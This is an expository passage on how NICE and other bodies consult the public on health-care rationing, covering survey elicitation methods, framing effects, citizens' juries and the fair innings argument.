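The Council's conclusions were supposed to inform *Social value judgements*, a document NICE's board published in 2005 and revised in 2008. It combined Daniels and Sabin's conditions for a fair process with a commitment to consider opportunity cost. The 2008 edition had eight principles. Committees were not to recommend a treatment without enough evidence, and had to consider cost-effectiveness without deciding on that alone. They could restrict a treatment to one age group or sex only if there was clear evidence that it worked better for that group, another reason related to fairness to society, or a legal requirement. Another principle was that NICE should consider comments on its drafts but use its own judgement.

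In January 2020 NICE replaced this document with a shorter set of 13 principles. Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles of the UK's National Institute*, compared the texts by sorting their content into procedure (matters such as consultation), substance (the grounds for a decision) and background. Procedure rose from 15% of the 2008 edition to 45% of the new document, and substance fell from 50% to 32%. NICE's main aim, getting the most health from its budget, received 306 words.

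One researcher did the coding, so the percentages are approximate, and brevity doesn't prove that NICE was being secretive. Charlton's stronger evidence is the specific omissions. In 2020 NICE was accepting prices of about £50,000 per QALY for some life-extending treatments for people close to death, but the new principles did not mention this rule. For treatments for very rare diseases, NICE wrote only that "a different threshold" applied, without giving the figure or the reason. It stated the lower end of its normal range, £20,000, but left out the upper end, £30,000.

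NICE answered that people should read the principles alongside its technical manuals, which contain the rules. One group responding to the consultation compared this to handing people the New Testament to show them what Christians value. Charlton seems right to argue that the manuals run to hundreds of technical pages and rarely explain why NICE prefers one group of patients to another. NICE published its rules, but a patient who wanted to challenge one needed to know the reason for it, and under Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition NICE should have published its reasons too.

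Charlton and Weale (2021), in *Exorcising the positivist ghost in the priority-setting machine*, trace an older problem with the phrase "social value judgement" to a time when logical positivism influenced welfare economists. Logical positivists held that a claim can be true or false only if logic or observation can test it. On that view, moral claims look like attitudes, which an institution can collect and add to its analysis but can hardly argue about. Charlton and Weale think this vocabulary is part of the reason NICE could not fully explain its decisions. They would prefer NICE to describe its work as public reasoning about coherent principles of action. If they are right, restoring the 2008 document would not be enough to solve the problem.

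### NICE Listens

The Council's successor, NICE Listens, began in 2019. In a contract notice, NICE describes it as performing a similar function in "a more flexible format". Outside contractors run each dialogue with new participants, help them agree on recommendations, and report to NICE. Members of the old Council could build up experience over several years. The new participants lack that experience, but they also have less time to absorb NICE's way of thinking.

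According to NICE, 28 people discussed health inequalities in 2021, 23 discussed environmental sustainability in 2022, and 56 discussed which topics NICE should choose for guidance in 2023. A fourth dialogue, in 2025, was about severity. NICE's executives and board use the recommendations to inform their work.

### Framing, replying and overruling

The Salford meeting went badly partly because NICE had asked such an open question. In 2023 it asked a narrower one. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *NICE Listens Prioritisation Dialogue* lists six factors that NICE proposed as a starting point: health and care need, available evidence, effects on the health system, effects on the budget, health inequalities, and environmental sustainability. This produced findings that NICE could use, and they went into its framework for choosing topics, but it probably also made participants less likely to suggest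 a seventh factor. Atkinson and Sheard admire how Climate Assembly UK handled this problem. Six parliamentary committees called for the assembly in 2019 to consider how the country could reach net zero emissions by 2050, a direct question that left the means open.

A body that asks the public for advice can also commit to answering it. NICE's board discussed the Council's reports but decided for itself what to do with them. Brian Brown, a plumber who sat on the Council from 2002 to 2006, thought NICE was still struggling with how to use what members produced. If the board had published a reply to each conclusion, saying whether it accepted the conclusion and why, he would have known how it used their work. The replies would also have shown whether the Council ever changed the board's mind. The evidence for that now comes from the memories of people who were there.

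Somebody can nearly always overrule the public, and the arrangements differ mainly in how visible this is. The Dutch minister receives formal advice and may reject it. In England, companies and patient groups could appeal against NICE's guidance, but Sabik and Lie describe only three grounds: NICE had acted unfairly or broken its own procedures, the guidance was perverse given the evidence, or NICE had exceeded its powers. Conflict with the Citizens Council's advice was not among them. Ministers can also bypass the process, as they did when they agreed the 2026 threshold range in a trade deal. People can at least see and criticise a minister's decision to do this, whereas a board can overrule a citizens' report by not using it.

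## Writing the questions: elicitation methods and framing effects

The Citizens Council struggled with its first question because it was too open. Survey questions are usually easier to answer, and researchers can turn almost any answer into a number, but a different question to the same people might have produced a different number. The main elicitation methods, the kinds of question researchers use to measure preferences, differ in what people have to compare.

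### Ratings and rankings

Researchers can ask people how fair a rule seems. In *Attribute framing affects the perceived fairness of health care allocation principles*, Gamliel and Peer (2010) told students about a hospital with 50 heart patients whose lives were at risk without a transplant, but only 25 hearts. Thirty students rated four ways of choosing the 25 patients, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). The average ratings were 6.23 for choosing those in greatest need, 5.03 for those who had waited longest, 4.03 for a random draw, and 3.63 for those least responsible for their illness.

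These averages put the principles in order but don't help when the principles conflict. If one patient is slightly sicker and another has waited three years longer, a gap of 1.2 points isn't enough to decide who should get the heart. Rankings contain even less information, because people put need first whether they think it matters ten times as much as waiting time or only slightly more.

### Person trade-off

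In a person trade-off, people weigh numbers of patients against each other. Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Trading people versus trading time*, asked members of the public to imagine sitting on a panel that had to choose between two treatments. In one version, interviewers asked how many patients the panel would have to cure of moderate leg pain to do as much good as curing 100 of severe shortness of breath.

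Suppose someone says that treating 175 moderately ill patients is as good as treating 100 severely ill ones. That answer gives each severely ill patient a weight of 175 ÷ 100, or 1.75, which is close to the 1.7 by which NICE multiplies QALYs for the most severe conditions. But the two figures are comparable only if every patient gains the same amount of health. If each severely ill patient gains half a QALY and each moderately ill patient gains a quarter, someone who cared only about total health would have answered 200. An answer of 175 implies a weight of 0.875 per QALY, so this person gives the severely ill slightly less priority than the default rule of counting every QALY equally does.

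Erik Nord, a Norwegian health economist whom Damschroder and colleagues quote, thought this was the obvious way to find out how the public would trade some people's health against other people's. But the answers can be erratic, since respondents can name any number, even a million. When participants could not think of a number, Damschroder and colleagues' interviewers narrowed one down from an upper limit of six billion, roughly the world's population at the time. Other researchers raise or lower the number step by step, and their results differ depending on which direction they go.

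One person's answers are also often inconsistent with each other. If curing one patient with disease A is as good as curing two with B, and curing one with B is as good as curing three with C, then curing one with A should be as good as curing six with C. *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle* tested this with questions about patients of different ages, and very few answers met the condition. The averages did meet it once the researchers excluded people whose preferences were not even in a consistent order. Baron and Ubel (2002), in *Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments*, found inconsistent ratios both in person trade-offs and in direct judgments of the ratio.

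Researchers then have to combine the answers, and the result can depend heavily on whether they use the median or the mean. Suppose five people say that treating 100 severely ill patients is as good as treating 100, 120, 175, 300 and 10,000 moderately ill ones, respectively. The median is 175, which gives a weight of 1.75. The mean is 2,139, which gives a weight of more than 21, nearly all of it from one person's answer. But if 51% of people want equal priority, the median weight is 1 however much priority the other 49% would give the severely ill.

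The arithmetic mean of ratios can also support contradictory conclusions, depending on which group is the numerator. Suppose one person gives a severely ill patient twice the weight of a moderately ill one, and another person gives half the weight. The mean relative weight on the severely ill is 1.25. If an analyst inverts the ratios, the mean relative weight on the moderately ill is also 1.25, so each group seems to deserve 25% more weight than the other. The geometric mean, here the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1 either way.

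### Discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between described options, and researchers estimate the weight of each feature from those choices, so participants don't have to state the weights themselves. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) used questions of this form to ask which of two patients should receive a single available kidney. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, had waited five years, had one elderly dependant, would be able to work 20 hours a week and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three years, had no elderly dependants, would be able to work 40 hours a week and was obese. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time.

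A common model for such data is

ln(probability of choosing A ÷ probability of choosing B) = β₁ × (difference in feature 1) + β₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

Each β is the weight of a feature. If the weights were 0.10 for each year of life gained and 0.05 for each year of waiting, one year of life would count as much as two years of waiting. A patient who would gain five more years than another patient, but had waited four years less, would score 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 higher, and the model predicts that people would choose this patient about 57% of the time.

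Researchers can turn choices between groups of patients into equity weights, multipliers that make a QALY count for more when it goes to a favoured group. In *The relative societal value of health gains to different beneficiaries*, Dolan, Edlin and Tsuchiya (2008) asked people which group they would recommend that NICE choose. Using a statistical model, they estimated that a small health benefit was worth about 30% more when it went to a group with a life expectancy of 75 than when it went to one with a life expectancy of 82.

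The simple model assumes that people trade features off at a fixed rate, so it fits badly with people who follow a rule such as "the longest wait goes first, and everything else only breaks ties". To avoid limiting people to the researchers' own list of features, the interviewers in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) first asked each person which features of a kidney patient should count. They then made up two patients, with one of those features favoring the first patient and another favoring the second.

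### Dividing a budget

People can also divide money between groups, as the Australian participants did with their imaginary $12 million. *Societal perspective on access to publicly subsidised medicines*, a survey of 3,080 Australian adults, covered 12 possible grounds for priority. Respondents first divided the money between two groups, assuming treatment worked equally well for both. About half (1,533) then reconsidered, assuming one group would gain a little health and the other a considerable amount.

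On 11 of the 12 grounds, opinion moved towards the group with more to gain. The exception was treatment at the end of life, where 24.2% favoured the group with the smaller gain before and after. In an Iranian survey with the same design, *Public preferences regarding the priority setting criteria of health interventions*, when the groups differed in severity, the odds of favouring the group that now gained less fell by 69%. If half the respondents had favoured that group at first, about 24% would have favoured it afterwards.

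A survey that stopped after the first round would have exaggerated how much priority people wanted to give on most of these grounds. Even the second round doesn't produce a numerical weight, because "a little" and "considerable" don't specify amounts.

### Comparing the principles themselves

In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare principles instead of patients. The organisers of US organ allocation used it in 2022 to collect views on a new kidney rule. A typical question would be whether expected survival matters more than waiting time, and how many times more. Suppose someone says that survival matters 3 times as much as waiting time and 5 times as much as the distance the organ has to travel, and that waiting time matters 2 times as much as distance. The answers go into a grid, with each reversed comparison as a fraction:

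| | Survival | Waiting time | Distance | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Waiting time | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Distance | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of the product of its three numbers, so for survival it is the cube root of 15. Dividing each row's geometric mean by the total of all the means, 3.80, gives weights that add up to 1.

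This person's answers were slightly inconsistent. If survival matters 3 times as much as waiting time, and waiting time 2 times as much as distance, survival should matter 6 times as much as distance, not 5. Changing the 5 to a 6 would move the weights only to 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. A more serious problem is that "3 times as important" has no clear meaning unless people know what amounts they are comparing. Two people who would agree about every actual pair of patients will still answer differently if one imagines waits that differ by a month and the other imagines waits that differ by eight years.

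### How wording changes the answers

Peter Ubel, a physician, gave each of 479 prospective jurors in Philadelphia one of six versions of a questionnaire. Every version described severely ill patients whom treatment would help a little and moderately ill patients whom it would help considerably. According to *How stable are people's preferences for giving priority to severely ill patients?*, fairly minor changes in wording significantly reduced the priority that people gave to the severely ill. Many people still gave the severely ill some priority, so the direction of the preference seems more trustworthy than its size.

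Fairness ratings can also depend on whether a question describes who will receive treatment or who will be denied it. Gamliel and Peer asked some students about a rule for who would receive a lung transplant and others about the same rule in terms of who would not. Giving lungs to the patients who had waited longest scored 5.48 out of 7 for fairness, while refusing them to the patients who had waited the shortest time scored 4.33. Ratings of a random draw hardly differed (4.70 and 4.48). In a second experiment, the effect was smaller for waiting time, and it disappeared for personal responsibility in a question about an AIDS vaccine. The participants were all students, and most were women, but a body that consults the public should probably expect more approval if it asks who gets priority than if it asks who will go without.

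Colby, DeWitt and Chapman (2015), in *Grouping Promotes Equality*, varied whether people saw patients as individuals or as groups. Participants had six kidneys to allocate among 12 patients, half of whom had a high chance of a successful transplant and half a low one. When the chance appeared under each patient's photograph, 64% of participants gave every kidney to the patients with a high chance. When it appeared only as a heading over each group, 46% did. The share was also 64% when participants decided patient by patient, and 47% when they entered a number of kidneys for each group.

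In a later experiment with 1,000 people, everyone saw each patient's chance and decided patient by patient. Adding a line down the screen and a heading over each half gave participants no new information, but it made them less likely to give all the kidneys to the patients with the best chance. Colby and colleagues regard this as a loss of efficiency caused by a rule of thumb about sharing. Someone who thinks patients with a poor prognosis deserve some chance could reply that the grouping reminded people of a real moral concern. The experiment can't settle which interpretation is right. Neither presentation is obviously neutral, because allocation rules apply to groups while surgeons transplant organs into individuals.

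Ubel, Baron and Asch had found that most people would rather offer a less effective screening test to everybody on Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people with low incomes, than a more effective one to half of them at the same cost. In *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect* (2001), they found that the preference for wider coverage was stronger when the wider option reached the whole population than when it reached only half. Some people apparently wanted to leave nobody out, and cared less about coverage if somebody would be left out anyway. But a test that reaches everyone in one state reaches only some of the people in two states, so the researchers' choice of population affects the answer.

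Respondents may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. In *Measuring people's preferences regarding ageism in health*, Tsuchiya, Dolan and Shaw (2003) asked British respondents to choose between patients of different ages who would benefit for a fixed period. Respondents seemed to assume that the benefit would last for the rest of the patient's life, even after being told otherwise. This mistake was less of a problem when the researchers first asked about a lifelong benefit. They therefore advise asking the question people probably have in mind before the one researchers want answered. Otherwise, an apparent preference for the young could partly be a preference for the longer benefit that people imagined.

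Researchers often describe patients abstractly, to avoid triggering prejudice or sympathy. This can hide things people care about. In *Do respondents completing abstract, hypothetical priority-setting exercises agree with the policy implications* (2015), a study by the Office of Health Economics for a pharmaceutical group, Shah, Chapman and colleagues gave people the same choices in two forms. In one choice, group A would live six months without treatment and gain six more with it, while group B would live three years and gain one more. With diagrams and bullet points, 56.7% chose group B. With a fuller description that included the patients' age, 75 in both groups, 67.0% did. Respondents could have worked out from the diagrams that the patients were probably old, but only one of 18 people in the accompanying focus groups mentioned the relevant figure. A quarter of the survey's respondents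 changed their answer between the two versions, some in each direction.

More realistic descriptions can also make people less egalitarian. *Public preferences to trade-off gains in total health for health equality* (Comerford, Tufte-Hewett and Bridger, 2023) found that people were less willing to give up total health for equality in a COVID-19 scenario than in an abstract one. Labels also affect responses. In Dolan and colleagues' study, patients whose illness came partly from "some bad choices" had a weight of 0.92, compared with 1 for bad luck. The weight fell to about 0.80 when the researchers called the illness "obesity-related".

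### Checking a survey

Readers deciding whether to rely on a survey can check if the researchers repeated any questions. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared every time with the patients and features in a different order. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants almost never changed their minds about three easy pairs, but they departed from their own usual choice 12–14% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five people gave the same answer to every repeated pair in every session.

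For comparison, someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would depart from their more common answer only about 41% of the time. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person on different days agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting models to few answers, since even models of a perfectly consistent imaginary respondent agreed on only 88.6%.

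Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. They took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, and they changed their minds more often when their own weights rated the two patients nearly equal. Researchers most need these close cases, because they show where a person's priority switches from one patient to the other.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. Some people seemed to use fewer features over time, while others varied more or less at random. Both teams were concerned about AI systems trained on people's moral choices, and Keswani and colleagues ask whether such a system should follow the earlier preference,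 the later one or neither. A committee drafting a kidney rule faces the same question. The later answer is better if the person has thought harder but may be worse if they are just tired, and it's impossible to tell which happened from the choices alone.

Another check is whether the researchers used a second method. Damschroder and colleagues gave the same people both a person trade-off and a time trade-off, the method behind NICE's health-state values. If someone's time trade-off puts paraplegia at 0.8, then by QALY arithmetic, saving 100 people who will be in full health is as good as saving 125 people with paraplegia (100 ÷ 0.8). But earlier person trade-off studies had found that the public values the two groups' lives almost equally. To find out why, the researchers had people think aloud. Among the 22 who compared saving lives, 68% mentioned something other than total health in the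 person trade-off, such as equality or avoiding discrimination, but only 5% did in the time trade-off. When two methods give different results because people are thinking about different things, averaging the results would be a mistake. The interviewers instead showed participants both numbers and asked which was closer to what they thought.

Answers can also depend on whether people are allowed to decline to choose. In Shah and colleagues' survey, 62.3% chose the group with the larger gain over the group nearer to death when they had to treat only one. When they could split the money evenly, only 29.3% still gave all of it to the group with the larger gain. Across nine choices, between 52% and 83% of respondents took the even split. It was most popular in the easiest choice, between ten extra years and five for otherwise identical patients. Most of Ubel's jurors also divided resources evenly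 when the questionnaire explicitly offered that option.

An even split can mean that someone is indifferent, wants everyone to have a chance, or would rather not think about the choice. Researchers often leave the option out because it lets people avoid choosing, and Shah and colleagues relied mainly on the forced choices. Asking both ways, as they did, at least shows how many people hold a view strongly. Some people reject the whole exercise. One of Damschroder and colleagues' participants called the person trade-off questions "disgusting" and compared them to choosing between one's children. The researchers excluded this person and one other who protested. Excluding people is understandable when they give no number to analyse, but a survey that drops many of them overstates how willing the public is to make trade-offs.

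For a rule-maker, the most important check is whether people accept the rule that follows from their answers. Shah and colleagues told respondents what their choices seemed to imply, for instance that the health service should give priority to patients who are very ill, and asked whether they agreed. For three such statements, 63%, 65% and 55% agreed, but only 86 of the 300 people in the results agreed with all three. Outright disagreement was less common than "it depends", and some respondents wanted to know what "very ill" meant. These figures may overstate agreement, because the researchers had just told people that this was their view. Mismatches between choices and statements were more common in the focus groups, where participants picked between the statements themselves.

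Shah and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment for England's Department of Health, in which researchers used a statistical model and found consistent support for giving priority to patients near the end of life. But when they asked the same respondents about the general principle, 12% wanted priority for people expected to die soon and 88% for those who would benefit most.

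## Letting people deliberate before they answer

Citizens' juries give people days to question experts and argue with one another. Organisers hope that jurors will then understand a rationing choice better than survey respondents do, think about more than their own interests and be able to explain their answers. Juries are expensive for the number of people they reach, so health systems need to know whether deliberation changes people's views, and whether it does so for good reasons.

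### How a jury works

*Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion* (Stafinski, Street and colleagues, 2022) describes how organisers recruited a jury in Alberta, Canada, to consider paying for very expensive drugs for very rare diseases. They posted 3,000 letters to random addresses, interviewed the 123 people who replied, and turned away anyone who worked in health care or belonged to a patient group. From the rest they picked 16 who roughly matched the province's population, and offered each 400 Canadian dollars.

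The organisers also choose the question jurors will answer, usually with advice from a steering group. Mosconi, Colombo and colleagues (2016), in *Involving a Citizens' Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer*, asked an Italian jury whether the national health service should "discourage or recommend" the PSA blood test for men aged 55 to 69. They mentioned the health service so that jurors would consider the common good and not only their own health.

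The Italian jurors read a 30-page booklet and then questioned nine experts over two days. On the second afternoon they met in private for four hours with a psychologist, who helped them share their views freely. One juror drafted the verdict and the reasons for it, and the others amended and approved the draft. A government agency that had helped organise the jury sent the result to health service bodies and medical societies. Participants in NICE's dialogues, by contrast, don't vote on a verdict or write their own report.

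### What changes when people talk

Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999), in *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, studied how discussion affects people's views when they are given no new information. Sixty patients from two general practices in York were split into ten small groups, which each met twice, two weeks apart. The moderators supplied no facts and mostly kept the conversation going. Participants answered the same questions at the beginning and the end, including whether each of 21 characteristics should raise or lower a patient's priority.

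About half of the participants at first wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs, but many no longer did by the end. Across all 21 characteristics, participants changed their answer to "the same priority" 105 times and away from it only 17 times. If they had been changing their answers at random, the two numbers should have been closer.

But participants did not become more lenient about responsibility in general. When the questionnaire asked about people largely responsible for their own illness, support for giving them lower priority rose from 28% to 35%, a difference of only four people. Giving everyone the same priority can also be a way to avoid a hard choice in front of others, similar to the even splits that survey respondents prefer. Dolan and colleagues thought participants had come to see how complicated the choices were. By the end, fewer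 participants wanted the public to have more say, and fewer wanted managers to have less say.

The Dutch Citizen Forum of 2017 gave people information and much more time. Over three weekends, 24 people discussed whether public insurance should cover eight kinds of care, including braces for teenagers, treatment for a rare disease and hip replacements for elderly people. The invitation mentioned only "a social issue", so it did not especially attract people with strong views on health care. For *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* (2020), Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues interviewed eight of the participants before and after the forum.

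Before deliberating, three of the eight participants thought the government could afford all basic care or could find the money in other budgets, and two thought it was wrong to consider cost when a life was at risk. Afterwards, all eight accepted that the budget could not cover everything. One still felt that the system should help everyone but had concluded that this was "not realistic".

Four of the eight came to think that a doctor's or patient's belief that a treatment works could be enough to justify paying for it, a shift few health economists would welcome. One of them attributed the change to other participants' personal stories. The forum also could not agree on whether to use the cost per QALY. Two participants thought it was an appropriate tool, and another rejected it because it discriminates against elderly people.

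### Large changes in Italy and Canada

The Italian jurors changed their minds more than any of these groups. The share who would recommend the PSA test to a relative fell from 60% before the meeting to 15% afterwards. All ten men had been willing to take the test themselves, but only one of the eight who stayed to the end still was. Of the 13 jurors who voted, ten wanted the health service to discourage the test. The deciding argument was that this would leave men free to have the test while protecting doctors who thought it unnecessary from lawsuits.

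Much of this change probably came from correcting the jurors' factual beliefs. They learned that the test misses many cancers, raises false alarms and leads to treatment that can cause incontinence and impotence. People who learn such things should change their minds, whatever their values.

The Canadian jurors' change is harder to explain this way. Before they met, most ranked the number of patients affected as the most important of four criteria, and afterwards most ranked it last. They came to care more about how ill patients were to begin with. They were willing to treat 100 patients instead of 10,000 with another condition if the 100 gained enough and the 10,000 would be left in a tolerable state. Counting QALYs would favor that choice only if each of the 100 gained more than 100 times as much as each of the 10,000.

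The order of the exercise may have influenced the result. Jurors first agreed on which treatment to fund, and only then learned that it would reach 100 people and the alternative 10,000. It's harder for a group to reverse a decision it has just debated and reached than to decide with the numbers known from the start. The witnesses included a patient, a patient's parent, a doctor who treats rare diseases, a drug company representative and former health officials, but Stafinski and colleagues list nobody who spoke for patients with common diseases.

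The jurors also tried to invent a points system for comparing treatments but soon abandoned it, "going with the gut feeling" on some choices. A body that wants a formula would find such choices harder to use.

### A jury that ended further apart

In March 2018, 15 New Zealanders considered whether the law should let doctors provide or administer a lethal medicine to a patient who asked for it. Assisted dying is not a rationing question, but it depends at least as much on people's values. In *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying*, Walker, Egan and colleagues (2019) report that most jurors began in favour of a change, some were uncertain and one was opposed. At the end, nine were firmly in favour, five were firmly opposed, and one would support a change only for terminal illness. Four of the five opponents had started out uncertain or supportive.

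The experts don't seem to have pushed the group in one direction. Four of the seven argued against a change or explained why their profession mostly opposed it, and only two argued for it. Even so, the supporters stayed in the majority and became more certain.

Both sides on the jury agreed that a new law would carry risks, such as pressure on elderly people. They disagreed about whether safeguards could control those risks and how to weigh them against the suffering of patients who wanted to die. Better information might have narrowed their disagreement about safeguards, but not about how to weigh the risks against the suffering.

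The organisers had told the jury that it could end in disagreement. Walker and colleagues suggest that the organisers could instead have asked for a compromise that both sides could live with. If that is right, agreement in other juries may partly reflect what their organisers asked for. *Public attitudes and values in priority setting* describes deliberately looking for points on which participants still disagree as a way to avoid "shallow" consensus.

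### NICE's 2025 dialogue on severe disease

NICE hired The Social Agency, a research company, to find out what the public thought of its existing policy of giving extra weight to treatments for severe conditions. Thirty people joined the four workshops, which ran for ten hours in total between July and September 2025, and 23 stayed to the end. Participants could earn up to £375 each. Two workshops were online and two were in person, in London, Birmingham and Stockport.

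In the first workshop, moderators explained opportunity cost with Lego. A white base represented the NHS budget and each brick a treatment. Once bricks covered the base, a new one could go on only if someone took another off. A bigger brick represented a treatment that cost more but did no more good, and adding one meant taking off more of the others.

NICE found that learning about opportunity cost changed many participants' views about severity, but they drew different conclusions. Some wanted to fund whatever produced the most benefit overall, even if some people with severe conditions lost out. Others thought it unfair for anyone to lose care because their illness was less severe. Some worried that marginalised groups and people with rare conditions would suffer most from the cuts.

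In the third workshop, participants acted as a NICE committee and scored imaginary treatments for four conditions. Their scores did not follow severity closely:

| Condition treated | Average priority score | Common reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal muscular atrophy | 8.0 | Affects very young children |
| Sickle cell disease | 7.6 | Severe illness; treatment close to a cure |
| Asthma | 7.0 | Affects a very large number of people |
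| Pancreatic cancer | 4.9 | Two extra months of life, mostly for people over 70 |

NICE's rule would have given extra weight to pancreatic cancer but none to asthma. Most participants opposed giving extra weight to treatments that prolong the lives of older people close to death, and many preferred to spend the money on palliative care. They thought the current rule was better than the one it replaced, which had applied only at the end of life. But they disliked how often NICE still used the current rule for incurable cancers.

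Participants could not see why NICE multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7, and found both these weights and the cut-offs for applying them arbitrary. Some suggested a sliding scale. Otherwise, participants could say little more than that the numbers should be higher or lower, and they disagreed about which. NICE acknowledges in its methods annex that this kind of exercise is unsuitable for choosing specific values.

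Many participants wanted to give young people extra weight, so that everyone has a fair chance of a long life, but did not want older people to lose anything as a result. NICE cannot promise both on a fixed budget. A minority thought any use of age was discriminatory.

Of the majority who opposed extra weight for disadvantaged groups, some objected on principle, but more of them feared a public backlash. There were anti-immigration protests around the country at the time, and NICE does not know whether people would answer the same way in a calmer year. Twelve of the 23 people who finished were from minority ethnic backgrounds, so the panel's makeup alone does not explain the opposition. Yet some participants had given the sickle cell treatment a higher score because the disease mostly affects people with African or Caribbean family backgrounds. They were apparently more willing to consider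 disadvantage in a particular case than to write it into a rule.

### Better reasons, or the organisers' reasons?

Experts who lead a deliberation may steer the public toward the experts' own conclusions. In *Can democratic deliberation help the practice of democracy?*, Pielke recalls arguing alongside two colleagues that such exercises could be rule by experts under a democratic name.

NICE's dialogue gives this suspicion some support. The script for the first workshop had moderators tell participants that NICE's evidence "indicates that society believes" in spending more on severe conditions, though also that the evidence was not conclusive. In the second workshop, a professor of bioethics explained the principle of giving more to people in greater need, and many participants agreed with it. The Social Agency drafted the statements that participants discussed in the fourth workshop. Participants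 also wanted to debate NICE's normal cost-effectiveness threshold, but this was outside the scope of the exercise. Ministers announced an increase in the threshold ten weeks after the last workshop.

As precautions, the organisers read NICE's critics, invited four experts with different views of the severity rule, and added a session with committee members when participants asked how the rule worked in practice. Of the 20 people who filled in the final questionnaire, 17 thought the workshops fair and balanced. Participants also criticised NICE's weights and its ignorance of where the losses fall, which suggests they had not simply absorbed its views. But they could not object if the organisers left out facts they had never heard. One participant complained that the organisers had simplified so much that every answer needed the words "based on what we've been told".

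Participants' satisfaction with a discussion is not strong evidence that it changed anyone's mind, either. In *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes*, Knobloch and Gastil studied 15 citizens' panels that examined ballot proposals. They found that participants' ratings of the process were strongly linked to what they thought they had gained from it, but less strongly to changes in their opinions.

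Repeated surveys can help to show whether experts or discussion changed people's minds. South Korea's national health insurer asked 30 people whether families should pay part of the cost of a child's hospital care. It asked them before they heard from three experts, after the experts spoke, and again after a discussion. *A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops* (Lee, 2026) reports that about half the participants opposed charges at first and about a third were unsure. After the lectures they were evenly divided, and after the discussion more than 60% supported charges, even though one of the experts had started the campaign to abolish them.

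Lee still thinks the results are of little use to policymakers. Participants had to choose what percentage families should pay, which depends partly on how families would react to different charges. Lee suspects that nobody gave participants information about those reactions, and doubts that they could have absorbed it in a day. *Public Preferences in Resource Allocation for Insurance Coverage of Dental Implant Service*, about another Korean jury, also criticises questions that were more technical than moral. NICE's participants had similar trouble with the severity weights of 1.2 and 1.7. Juries seem better suited to deciding which factors should count than to deciding exactly how much each should count.

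Few researchers have compared people who deliberated with people who did not. *Does deliberation make a difference?* set out to fill this gap with a controlled study of a panel on health goals. Stafinski and colleagues cite a randomised trial in the United States, which found that deliberation increased knowledge and changed attitudes, particularly towards the use of evidence. The trial is stronger evidence that people learn from deliberating than a before-and-after questionnaire would be, but people can know more and still reason badly.

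Most of the Australians in McKie and colleagues' discussion groups rejected putting the most cost-effective treatment first, so deliberation does not always lead people to the economists' answer.

### Can two dozen people speak for a country?

Citizens' juries cannot represent public opinion the way a good survey can. If 60% of a country held some view, the share in a random group of 23 could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Juries are not random groups either, because most invited people decline or don't reply. In New Zealand, 17 of about 150 people agreed to take part, and 13 of the 15 jurors were 50 or older. Mosconi and colleagues recruited from a volunteer group that already supported public health campaigns. NICE could not include a representative number of people with the most severe conditions, partly because it would have been wrong to ask dying patients to attend weeks of distressing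 discussions.

Defenders of juries reply that the aim is to collect a wide range of reasons, not to measure how many people hold each one. They can also point to some consistency between groups. In an earlier Canadian project, two juries did the same exercises and reached the same conclusions, and in York the changes of view did not depend on which of the ten groups people were in. This makes it less likely that a few forceful individuals produced the results, but it doesn't rule out the organisers' influence, since the groups in each project followed the same procedure.

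NICE plans to use its dialogue to design a survey of a large, representative sample. It is sensible to identify the considerations with a small group and then measure how many people share them with a large one, but the survey's respondents, unlike the dialogue's participants, will not have had ten hours to learn about opportunity cost. If the results conflict, NICE will have to decide whether it wants the public's current view or the one the public might hold if it knew more.

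### Do the changes last?

Most of these studies can't show whether the effects of deliberation last, because the researchers asked their final questions on the last day or within a few weeks. Members of the two earlier Canadian juries, though, still held their views months later. Stanford FSI's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* describes lasting effects from three days of discussion among 523 American voters, whom researchers compared with 844 others, but the effects were on civic engagement, not views about health care.

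Even lasting changes in opinion are limited to the people who took part. After the Dutch forum, one participant complained that the popular media never explain that paying for one treatment means not paying for another. A minister who follows a jury's advice has to defend it to millions of people who did not attend the three weekends.

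## Reading the answers on age: the fair innings argument

Age often affects which of two patients people would save, and they usually favour the younger one. A rule-maker can't do much with that preference without knowing the reason for it. Some people favour the young because younger patients stand to gain more years of life. Others think working-age adults do more for everyone else, by earning money and raising children. Others think it fair to help people who have had less life so far. Only this last view is the fair innings argument, which holds that everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, so those who have had less of it have a stronger claim.

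Health economists call these views health-maximisation ageism, productivity ageism and fair innings ageism, using "ageism" more as a label than an accusation. The three lead to different rules. Someone who only wants to save as many years as possible will choose a 70-year-old over a 20-year-old who has only months to live even with treatment. Counting every QALY equally already satisfies this view. Someone who cares about productivity might put a 35-year-old ahead of a baby, while someone who accepts the fair innings argument would put the baby first.

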